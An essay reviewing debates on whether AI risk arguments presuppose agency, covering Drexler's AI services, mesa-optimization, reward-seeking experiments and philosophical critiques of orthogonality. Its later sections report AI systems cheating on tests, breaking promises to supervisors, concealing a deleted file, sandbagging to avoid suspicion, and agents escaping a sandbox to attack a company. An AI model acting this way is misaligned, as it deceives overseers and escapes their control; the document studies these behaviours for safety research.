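1. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
2. Translating one particular sentence is a possible final goal.
3. So a system of any level of intelligence could have that goal and no other.
4. Gaining resources or ensuring its own long-term survival would not help the system to translate the sentence.
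5. So a high level of intelligence does not by itself lead a system to seek resources or survival.

Step 4 needs more care than the others. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky observed that even a narrow goal, such as playing the best possible game of chess, could be pursued by turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. The goal "Translate this sentence as well as possible" is open-ended in the same way, but "Translate it well within half a second, using this one computer" is not, because it includes limits on time and equipment.

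With that correction, the argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone leads to power-seeking. It is weaker against Bostrom, who claimed only that instrumental convergence holds for a wide range of goals. Step 3, like the orthogonality thesis, is only about what is possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals training will produce or which tasks people will assign. Drexler therefore needs the further claim that bounded tasks can cover nearly everything people want from AI.

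### General capability as a pool of services

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. He calls his proposal "comprehensive AI services", where "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence". The collection of services is general because some of them develop new services, though no single system has to be general.

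Suppose a hospital needs to translate patients' records from Somali into Welsh, and no existing system handles that pair of languages. One service discusses the request with the staff. Others collect texts, train several candidate systems, test them for mistakes in drug names, and check the chosen one once it is in use. Each job has its own limits. The hospital has gained an ability that didn't exist before, though no system has modified itself and the finished translator can't build another translator.

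Translation is also Drexler's main example of how much knowledge a bounded service can have. A perfect translator would need to understand history, chemistry, sport and human motives, because people write about all of them. Google had already trained a single 278-million-parameter network on twelve language pairs. The network represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages, which Drexler takes as a sign that it had learned something about meaning. But its only task was still to translate text.

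Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can also automate the tasks that make up AI research. Better AI would then speed up the development of still better AI. This is the "intelligence explosion" that Good predicted, which later writers usually pictured as one machine repeatedly improving itself. In Drexler's version, separate systems design chips, search for better networks and write tests, and the research process as a whole improves itself.

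Learning can also be faster when it is kept separate from the systems that act. A fleet of a thousand self-driving cars gathers a thousand hours of experience in an hour, which would take one car nearly six weeks of non-stop driving. The manufacturer can train an update on all of that experience, test the update and send it to every car, so a car that learned only from its own journeys couldn't compete.

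Drexler shows that AI can improve AI without a program that rewrites its own code. This is a strong answer to one old reason for expecting agents, the idea that AGI would come from such a program. However, he does not show that the resulting services will stay separate and limited.

### How services might become agents

Drexler concedes that people may build dangerous agents on purpose. He also thinks that a group of AI services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler creatures, and competition between AI systems could have a similar effect.

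Drexler already sees a mild form of this in the world economy, which as a whole acquires resources, improves its technology and protects its machinery, although nobody directs all of it. He calls such tendencies "tropisms", a biological term for movements like a plant's growth toward light, and denies that they amount to a will. That seems right, but such tendencies can still do harm, so calling them tropisms doesn't settle how worried we should be.

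Ngo agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he objects that Drexler faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo gives writing his reply to Drexler as an example of a task that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of the theory in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Training might discover a good way to divide the work, but then the developers might not know what each part was doing. A system with specialized parts also isn't necessarily a safe collection of services, since the lobes of a human brain are specialized too.

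Shah also noted that in computer vision and language processing, networks trained on a whole task at once had overtaken systems assembled from separate parts. Shah expected the same to happen to services. For each kind of task, a structured collection of services would come first, and a unified system would replace it once there was enough data and computing power. Drexler argues in his report that it makes little sense to train one system on everything at once, because holding a conversation, driving a car and doing AI research have different inputs and standards of success.

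Even if the services stay separate, something has to combine them when a new task comes up. Ngo imagines an "overseer" that can plan, understands the world broadly and follows complicated projects over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them. He also describes a company where one AI gives advice, another carries it out, and the chief executive can no longer improve on the work of either. The owners might then remove the executive and tell the combined system to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

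Shah discussed a smaller version of the problem with another reader of the report. One service spends an hour writing a plan, and a second carries out the plan's next step. Both are bounded, and Shah at first thought the pair would have no reason to seek power. The other reader asked what would stop the planner, if told to cure cancer, from writing a plan that involved deceiving people who might interfere. Shah conceded the point but thought the danger was now in the plan rather than the system. This is an improvement, because people can read a plan before anyone carries it out. But Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, that people can't always tell a good plan from a disastrous one, applies here too.

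Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex review was more sympathetic but raised several doubts. An AI planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, would have few past cases to learn from, so it would need something like common sense, which people seem to get from knowing about thousands of different subjects. Alexander reports that Drexler accepts this and would still call the system a service. Ngo worried that "service" might become as vague as "AGI", and this example supports him. If a system with broad common sense that plans for nuclear war is a service, calling something a service doesn't show that it is safe.

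Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, and whether thinking can be separated from agency at all, since people constantly choose where to look, what to read and whose advice to ask. AI had so far solved hard problems without making such choices in an agent-like way, but he didn't know whether that could continue. He was raising Gwern's claim about learning as an open question.

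### Drexler's reassessment after language models

Language models soon provided evidence on some of these questions. OpenAI published the first paper on GPT-2, an early language model, a month after Drexler's report appeared. In 2023, Drexler reassessed his arguments.

Drexler had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, a single network could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. This fits badly with the comparison to race cars and buses, since being able to do one job didn't prevent the network from doing the others. Drexler admitted that this significantly weakened his argument that a unified system would be too complicated to build, though he didn't think it settled the question. He also came to think that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them.

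Other parts of Drexler's theory held up better. Companies were adapting general models to particular roles, and people were mostly using them for limited tasks. The models had also learned a great deal without acting in the world, which supported his separation of learning from doing. He also worried less about teaching AI through open-ended exploration, since that no longer seemed the only way to acquire broad knowledge.

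Drexler took language models to show that intelligence can emerge without goals. But he added that the same model can play the part of an AI that has goals, and in doing so become one. Depending on the prompt, it might carry out a small task or propose a plan for conquering the world. He called this "far from reassuring". Language models are good evidence for his claim that capability and agency are different, but also evidence that a user may be able to give a capable system some agency with a few sentences of instructions.

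### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a problem that lets us test the services model on work no human had achieved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for roughly 90 years whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, by developing a singularity in finite time.

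Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found the proof using a model that is not publicly available. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the run took 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formal verification. If all the agents worked throughout the 88 hours, they did as much work as one agent working nonstop for a century.

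In several ways, this was a bounded service. People chose the problem, which the Clay Mathematics Institute had included in its list of prize problems in 2000. The product was a text, as it is in translation. The standard of success was also clear, because a program called Lean can check every step of a formal proof. The agents could not have passed this check by persuading a human reader. The job ended once they had a proof, and the proof remains useful even if the agents never run again.

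But the work inside those limits looks like the work of agents. *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes a cycle of constructing a solution, correcting it and verifying it. Nobody could have given the agents a complete list of steps, because nobody knew the proof. A system that keeps changing its approach until it reaches a target is an agent in the behavioural sense, unlike a translator that reads one sentence and produces another.

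Searching for a proof also has weaker natural limits than translation. A translator reaches the end of the text, but a search for a proof may never succeed, so someone has to decide when to stop. Extra computers also help with the search, as they wouldn't with translating a single sentence. A system determined to find the proof by any means would therefore have the same reason to acquire machinery as Minsky's chess player, while a system that does its assigned share of the work with the computers it has been given would not. Both could produce the same proof, so we can't tell from the proof which kind OpenAI's agents were.

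The run also doesn't settle the argument between Drexler and his critics about how capability will be organized. One powerful model did the work, which is closer to what Ngo and Shah expected than to a pool of specialized systems. But OpenAI ran it as thousands of agents, and Drexler argues that we shouldn't assume a group of agents is one large agent. The members may compete, criticize one another or fail to cooperate. If a single agent had handed out the work, that agent would have resembled Ngo's overseer, though with only one problem to solve.

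In his report, Drexler also says he thinks it is harder for AI systems to cooperate secretly against their users when there are many systems with different knowledge and objectives, and easier when the systems are alike. Ten thousand agents running on one model are alike, so they would be poor judges of one another's honesty. Lean provides an independent check because it works differently and has no stake in the outcome. Mathematics is unusual in having such a check. If the same agents had spent 88 hours designing a cancer drug or a company's plan, no program could have confirmed that every step was sound.

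## Arguments that training produces goals, 2019 to 2026

We can't tell from OpenAI's fluid-flow proof whether the agents that found it would have pursued it by any available means, but we might be able to tell from how developers make such systems. A training program repeatedly adjusts a large neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, so that the network scores better on some task. Nobody writes the network's behaviour line by line. If this process tends to produce networks that pursue goals, we have a reason to expect agents however we define intelligence.

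Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a designer optimizes a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for. A designer may try many shapes of bottle cap before finding one that keeps the water in, but the cap itself doesn't optimize for anything. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This is close to Carlsmith's agentic planning.

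Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible settings of the parameters. The network it produces may or may not be one. If it is, Hubinger and colleagues call it a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta". Their argument has three steps:

1. Training searches through the programs a network could run and keeps those that score well.
2. On some tasks, a program that searches for good actions scores better than one that doesn't.
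3. Training selects programs by their results, so the objective inside such a program may differ from the one the developers used to score it.

### Why training might favour search

A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network trained on it doesn't need to search. Chess has far too many positions to prepare a response to each, and the best chess programs of 2019 searched through possible moves. Their programmers had written the search procedure by hand, but Hubinger and colleagues thought a network that learned to play well without a built-in search procedure would plausibly have to develop its own.

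"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) describes the trade-off between training ready-made responses and training a search procedure in terms of bits of optimization power. Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and the network will face several kinds of situation that each require completely different behaviour. Training can divide all 1,000 bits among ready-made responses, or it can use 400 to build a search procedure and divide the other 600 among ready-made responses. The search procedure then adds 20 bits in whatever situation the network meets.

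| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation, ready-made responses only | Bits per situation, with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 + 20 = 26 |

In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, ready-made responses are better than search for ten kinds of situation but worse for a hundred. The model's main simplification, that tasks do not overlap, favours search. In practice, what a network learns from translating French probably helps it to translate Spanish.

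Their other main reason is that training tends to favour compact programs. Turn-by-turn directions through one long maze may take more space than a general method for solving any maze, so training on a single maze might produce a network that can solve any of them.

The paper also gives reasons to expect less search. Searching takes time, so training that penalizes slow answers will favour ready-made responses. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never produce a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. Developers could also keep each system's tasks narrow, and the paper mentions Drexler's AI services as a way to do this. Since then, developers have trained single networks on an enormous variety of tasks, the condition under which the argument gives the most reason to expect search.

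Step 2 is still a prediction about what training will find. Grace describes a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do it, and nothing in it would push it to become a more consistent agent. In 2022 she guessed that training was producing something more like this robot than a maximizer, though she said she didn't know.

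Looking inside a network might settle the matter, since the paper defines an optimizer by its internal workings. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss one attempt, which trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Their doubt about the mouse and the cheese applies here too, because such a classifier has trouble telling a goal from a more specific version of it. That could seriously limit its use for predicting what a powerful system will do, since "finish the task within the rules" is a more specific version of "finish the task."

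### The wrong objective

Another maze example illustrates step 3. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn the same reward. If the developers then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate skillfully to the furniture instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, but later the robot finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. The most worrying case is what they call deceptive alignment, in which a network understands the developers' objective but satisfies it only as a means to its own objective.

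In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the red-door problem in a video game called CoinRun. The agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it. It could still play the game well, but it used that skill for something nobody had intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous example of right outputs for the wrong reasons.

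What the CoinRun agent learned could be a goal (reach the end of the level) or a habit (keep running right and jump over obstacles). Both predict the same behaviour as long as the end is on the right. Højmark and colleagues mention the agent alongside a program that learned to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays by recognizing which hospital had taken them. That program made the same kind of mistake, but it clearly had no goal, since it only sorted pictures. This kind of mistake therefore doesn't necessarily show that a system has learned a goal.

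### Whether reward becomes the goal

Two arguments from 2022 applied this reasoning to large, general-purpose models that learn from human ratings. Ajeya Cotra argued that a model that understands how people are training it would do best by working out what earns a high rating, even where the raters are mistaken. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argued that training could give models goals that carry over to situations unlike any in training, and that models might seek power to achieve those goals. Both arguments rely on claims about what training rewards and what a capable model will notice, and neither depends on a definition of intelligence.

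The same year, Alex Turner objected that trained systems do not aim at reward. When an agent finds cheese and receives a reward, the training program strengthens whatever calculations led it there. The agent may never have any concept of reward, just as a dog can sit on command without having a theory of dog training. Turner's argument means we can't infer that a system wants reward from the fact that developers trained it with reward. The system could still have other goals, because strengthening the calculations that find cheese might produce an agent that pursues cheese.

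Researchers can test whether any model aims at reward. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, accept Turner's point that a model can reliably earn reward without representing it. They wanted to know whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. This is hard to see in ordinary use, because a model that aims to help its users and one that aims to score well behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want.

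The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which the two conflicted. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy was then given a task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capability and included no safety training.

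| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's behaviour changed almost completely with its beliefs about the grader, so a fixed habit of breaking promises can't explain it. Misunderstanding isn't a good explanation either, because the snapshot's written reasoning often acknowledged the conflict. In another test, a user asked for an odd number while stray text indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model answered 4.

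The researchers also checked that their method doesn't classify every model as a grader-pleaser. They trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's behaviour followed the preferences of the party it had learned to please.

There is also evidence from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this distinction grew during training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. In these cases, training with reward apparently did produce a model that represents reward, though Turner was right that it need not.

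This is the best evidence so far that training can produce an unintended goal, though the goal may be limited. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and they tested mainly programming. They also don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective. That difference matters to the catastrophe argument because only the second model would already have an aim beyond approval.

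### Counting the possible goals

Hubinger and colleagues rely partly on a counting argument. If many objectives fit the training data equally well and only one is intended, they argue, most networks that work by searching and score well in training will have a different objective. In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can hardly learn anything.

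Suppose there are only 20 possible pictures, and training gives a network the correct label, "cat" or "dog", for ten of them. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label the other ten, only one of which is entirely correct. If we count each way as equally likely, we should expect the network to get about half of the new pictures wrong. In practice, networks often label new pictures very well, because training doesn't choose at random among the rules that fit.

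Grace had made a similar point about faces. Someone drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but programs that learn from photographs almost never do. She thought that if AI learns human values as well as it learns faces, the remaining error might be small. She made an exception for a network that only pretends to have the values its developers want.

Defenders of the counting argument reply that we should give more weight to the objectives that training finds more easily. The 2019 paper already argued that training favours simple programs and that, among so many unintended objectives, some will probably be simpler than the intended one. Evolution, for example, made humans seek food and avoid pain, which are easy to sense. It didn't make them care about spreading their genes, which early humans couldn't have known about.

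This argument is better than a bare count, but it depends on what the training data contain. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an objective is especially hard to represent when the data contain little information about it. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want, so the intended objective may be much easier for them to learn than genetic fitness was for early humans.

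An experiment supports part of each side's case. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values their developers intended, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This fits the counting argument's prediction that the examples alone would not determine the values. But the developers influenced the result by choosing the documents, so it wasn't a random draw from all the values that fit the examples.

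Belrose and Pope also challenged the counting argument's assumption that a network has a slot for a goal, which almost anything could fill. If a goal is only a pattern in many learned behaviours, there may be no separate thing to count. This objection is central to the dispute about agency, whereas the rest of the counting argument concerns only whether a system's goals will be bad. The o3 experiment is some evidence against the objection, because changing one belief about the grader redirected the model's behaviour much as changing a destination redirects a driver. However, a general tendency to do what the grader rewards could itself be a pattern in many learned behaviours.

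### What cheating reveals

Most of the recent evidence of unintended goals comes from agents that cheat, for instance by tampering with a test instead of writing a program that passes it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it need not involve a goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, that a model might simply have learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped, without considering how its work is scored.

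A model that cheats may have a habit like this, may have misunderstood what the user allows, or may be pursuing a passing score by whatever means work. A clear prohibition should stop a model that has misunderstood. A model with a habit would probably keep cheating in much the same way, while a model pursuing a score would look for another way to get it.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested such prohibitions on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models had to find a hidden piece of text, and many looked up published solutions or read the answer from the testing system's files. The cheating rate was 33.0% without any warning and 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. This drop of about three quarters suggests that much of the cheating happened because nobody had told the models not to do it.

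The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the testing system. We would expect this shift if a model has the goal of getting the answer and one route is closed. It could also mean that the models that had searched the web stopped cheating while those that had probed the system continued. Four models cheated more after a warning, perhaps because it drew their attention to the possibility.

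Agents are also much more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, which could see their teammates' work. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's attempt. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no record of earlier attempts, 70% of these agents still cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no examples.

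What an agent had just read therefore affected its cheating more than any tendency to cheat it had before. This looks less like a stable goal from training than like bad behavior picked up from others. But the agents can't have copied cheats only because they took them as examples of what the rules allowed, since most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. An agent already intent on passing could also have learned from seeing a cheat that cheating was possible.

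Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, but the range is far too large for them to explain.

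In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Following an instruction badly is enough to explain this. The agent did free up the space, and it may not have mentioned the file because nobody had asked about it.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. CyberScoop adds that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to how capable it was, and that the researchers suspect training methods are responsible. This matters to the dispute about agency because, if capability brought the pursuit of scores with it, the most capable models should cheat the most. The cause seems instead to be how developers train a model, and the low rates of cheating at OpenAI and Anthropic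 suggest that developers can also train most of it away. But some models may behave well because they recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues found models that reasoned in this way, including one that chose what the users preferred because it expected graders to reward that.

Concealment is better evidence of a goal than cheating is, because a model that skips tests out of habit has no reason to hide it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and in 25 of these the agent both overstepped its task and used some form of deception. A list of known incidents doesn't show how common they are, but Højmark and colleagues describe a revealing case from Anthropic's documentation. A Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would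 look suspicious if anyone checks". The model chose its answer for the effect on what people would later believe, which is agentic planning and not just a reflex.

Faisal reports a larger incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Gaining unauthorized access in order to score well is the kind of behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. The goal of passing one test was apparently enough to produce it, even if the agents had no goal that lasted for years. Such an agent might stop once the test was over, but it can do a lot of damage before then.

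### Whether the assumption comes back

A critic might suspect that these arguments still assume agency, but in how they describe training rather than in how they define intelligence. Calling training an "optimizer" with an "objective" makes it easy to suppose that the trained model has an objective too.

Hubinger and colleagues explicitly reject that inference. They argue that training can heavily optimize a network that does not itself optimize for anything. In their toy model, all the bits can go into ready-made responses. They leave open which tasks and training methods will produce a network that searches.

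People who repeat the paper's conclusions can reintroduce the assumption of agency. The claim that most networks have the wrong objective applies only to networks that search and therefore have an objective. Someone who says that "training usually produces the wrong goals" has dropped that condition. The paper also defines a "behavioural objective" as whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize. Every system has one, even the robot that only twitches. Anyone who counts this as a goal has made every trained network an agent by definition, which is what the critics complain about.

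In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they assume that search gives a system enough structure for us to expect coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The catastrophe argument also requires an objective that makes power worth having, but a network that does search may have an objective as modest as a chess program's.

Developers could train that kind of objective directly by rewarding models for results that take months to achieve. Otherwise, the argument depends on goals learned on short tasks carrying over to much longer ones, as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect. A model whose goal is to pass today's test and a model whose goal is to pass every future test would get the same score today, like the two agents in the maze with the red doors.

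## The equivocation objection in philosophy, 2020 to 2026

The scope of a system's goals also matters in philosophers' versions of the objection. Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that a machine can be better than any human at some task without being a general agent, one that can act in many kinds of situation. Their main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. They call it superintelligent at chess but a far less general agent than a cat, which isn't superintelligent.

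Jebari and Lundborg use a standard philosophical model in which action requires both beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, so a better map helps you reach a destination but doesn't give you one. A desire in this sense doesn't have to involve feelings. They are willing to say that a thermostat desires to turn on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a certain reading.

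They call a desire "productive" if it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger makes it want to eat salad when it finds some, and would make it want something else in another place. AlphaZero's desire to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position can make it want to move a particular pawn, but not to do anything unrelated to the board. If AlphaZero had the more productive desire to win chess matches, and enough knowledge of the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

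Their argument has three steps:

1. Without outside influence, a system can get new desires only from the desires it already has.
2. An unproductive desire cannot give rise to a more productive one.
3. So a specialized system cannot turn itself into a general agent just by becoming more intelligent.

This is an objection to Bostrom's warning that agent-like behaviour could emerge spontaneously from powerful search. Jebari and Lundborg separately consider the possibility that developers build a general agent by mistake. They imagine an "Iron Ore AI" that wants to produce pig iron but at first knows too little to do harm. As it learns more, it discovers ore under people's homes and plans to remove them. Jebari and Lundborg think such an accident is unlikely, but they don't fully argue for this.

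Step 2 is nearly true by definition. If AlphaZero's desire could lead it to want something with a wider reach, that desire would already count as productive. So we can't use the argument to determine which desires a real machine has. A program that only arranges pieces could play the same chess as one that wants to win matches but knows nothing beyond the board.

Richard Ngo agreed that we need to separate agency from intelligence but thought Jebari and Lundborg had done it badly. They measure a system's intelligence by how well it achieves its own desires, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure covers a wide range of goals. Ngo objected that by Jebari and Lundborg's standard, a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent. He also thought that separating the two properly would mean moving beyond Legg and Hutter's definition.

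Ngo's more serious objection was to step 1. If new desires come only from old ones, it is unclear where a system's first desire comes from. He answered that training can change the system itself. A network learning to play the video game StarCraft starts with no desire to win and acquires one as the training program adjusts its parameters. Jebari and Lundborg could call this outside influence, which they allow. But Ngo argued that it is arbitrary whether we treat the training program as outside the agent or as part of it. If it is part of the agent, a system could develop general agency from within.

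Jebari and Lundborg are still right that a finished program like AlphaZero won't acquire a desire for paperclips by getting better at chess. Their argument is much less reassuring about a system whose training continues. Ngo's reply shows only that training could produce a general agent, so we need evidence such as the o3 experiment to find out what training actually produces.

### One word in two premises

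Müller and Cannon are less concerned with where goals come from than with what a highly intelligent system would do with the goals it has. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk as follows:

1. There is a realistic chance that people will build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

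They object that "intelligence" has to mean general intelligence in the first premise and instrumental intelligence in the second. The argument can be repaired only if the word has the same meaning in both premises, so they try each meaning in turn.

| Meaning in both premises | Premise 1 (out of control) | Premise 2 (any goals) |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | Plausible | Doubtful, because the AI could reflect on its goals |
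| Instrumental intelligence | Doubtful, because the AI would stay within its task | Plausible |

If "intelligence" means general intelligence, the problem is premise 2. People reflect on their goals, sometimes for ethical reasons, and change them. Müller and Cannon think that even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to reject that goal. They expect that a machine that thinks far better than humans could do the same.

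If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the problem is premise 1. AlphaZero is better than any human at its games but threatens nobody, because it evaluates only positions and moves in the game. To escape human control, it would have to take account of things outside the game, such as the possibility that someone could switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. They argue that a machine that can reconsider the problem as the general does has more than instrumental intelligence, and they see no reason why it would not also question its own goals.

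But the general may be a better example for their opponents. If she takes a wider view and decides to lose a battle in order to win the war, she changes her means but keeps her goal. She could also ask whether the war is worth winning, but she doesn't have to ask that to be an excellent general.

Müller and Cannon's objection differs from the objection that catastrophe arguments assume agency, because a machine that can reconsider its goals seems to be more of an agent than one that cannot. Their objection could be right even if every advanced AI had goals.

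Cannon presented the paper on the forum LessWrong in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. In the discussion, the two philosophers offered a version of the argument that avoids the equivocation. Its premises are that there is an existential risk if one AI system could both be out of human control and have any goals, and that such a system is a realistic prospect. This version is valid, so the dispute is now about whether one system could have both properties. The two philosophers doubted that one could, but stressed that they were not denying that AI poses an existential risk.

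One reader imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent without changing sides, because their loyalties came from history rather than logic. If this is possible, general intelligence is compatible with very different goals, even after reflection. That would support premise 2, but only as a claim about possibility. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a theoretical possibility and then use it in a way that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

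### Whether an intelligent machine would change its goal

Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon within months, arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. If a machine that maximizes paperclip production considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current one.

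He allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offer in return to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise. The machine would then rewrite its goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, treat such cases as counterexamples to a strong version of the thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. The cases do not refute a weaker version, which requires only that some suitable environment exists.

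Häggström also responds to Müller and Cannon's example of a vastly improved AlphaGo. People who fear AI catastrophe expect such a machine to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realize that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal.

Häggström replies that the machine can consider any claim that a human can, but need not conclude that it is true. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim that the killing is bad is false, and greater intelligence should make the machine less likely to believe it, just as it would make the machine less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "reduces pleasure or increases suffering", the machine may agree that the killing is bad and do it anyway, because it cares only about Go.

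Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that a machine may be able to change its goals but have no motive to do so. People revise many of their goals, but Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like our basic drives to eat and breathe, which we don't revise.

These are good answers to Müller and Cannon, but they assume an agent with a fixed goal. Häggström's paperclip machine has one from the start, and his Go machine has the goal of winning as many games as possible. Jebari and Lundborg's distinction shows that this is a large assumption, because a program can choose winning moves without having a goal of playing more games or staying switched on. Müller and Cannon had asked how a game-playing program would come to consider anything beyond the game, but Häggström describes only a machine that already does.

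A related difficulty arose when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximizer couldn't recognize that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had the goal of maximizing paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier to do. He later admitted that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that AI can have stable final goals, which is part of the theory he was defending.

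That assumption would be hard to defend if objective moral truths exist, if any sufficiently intelligent machine could discover them, and if knowing them would make it act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true. Even if they are, humans might not be safe, because a machine that discovered a duty to create as much pleasure as possible might replace our brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

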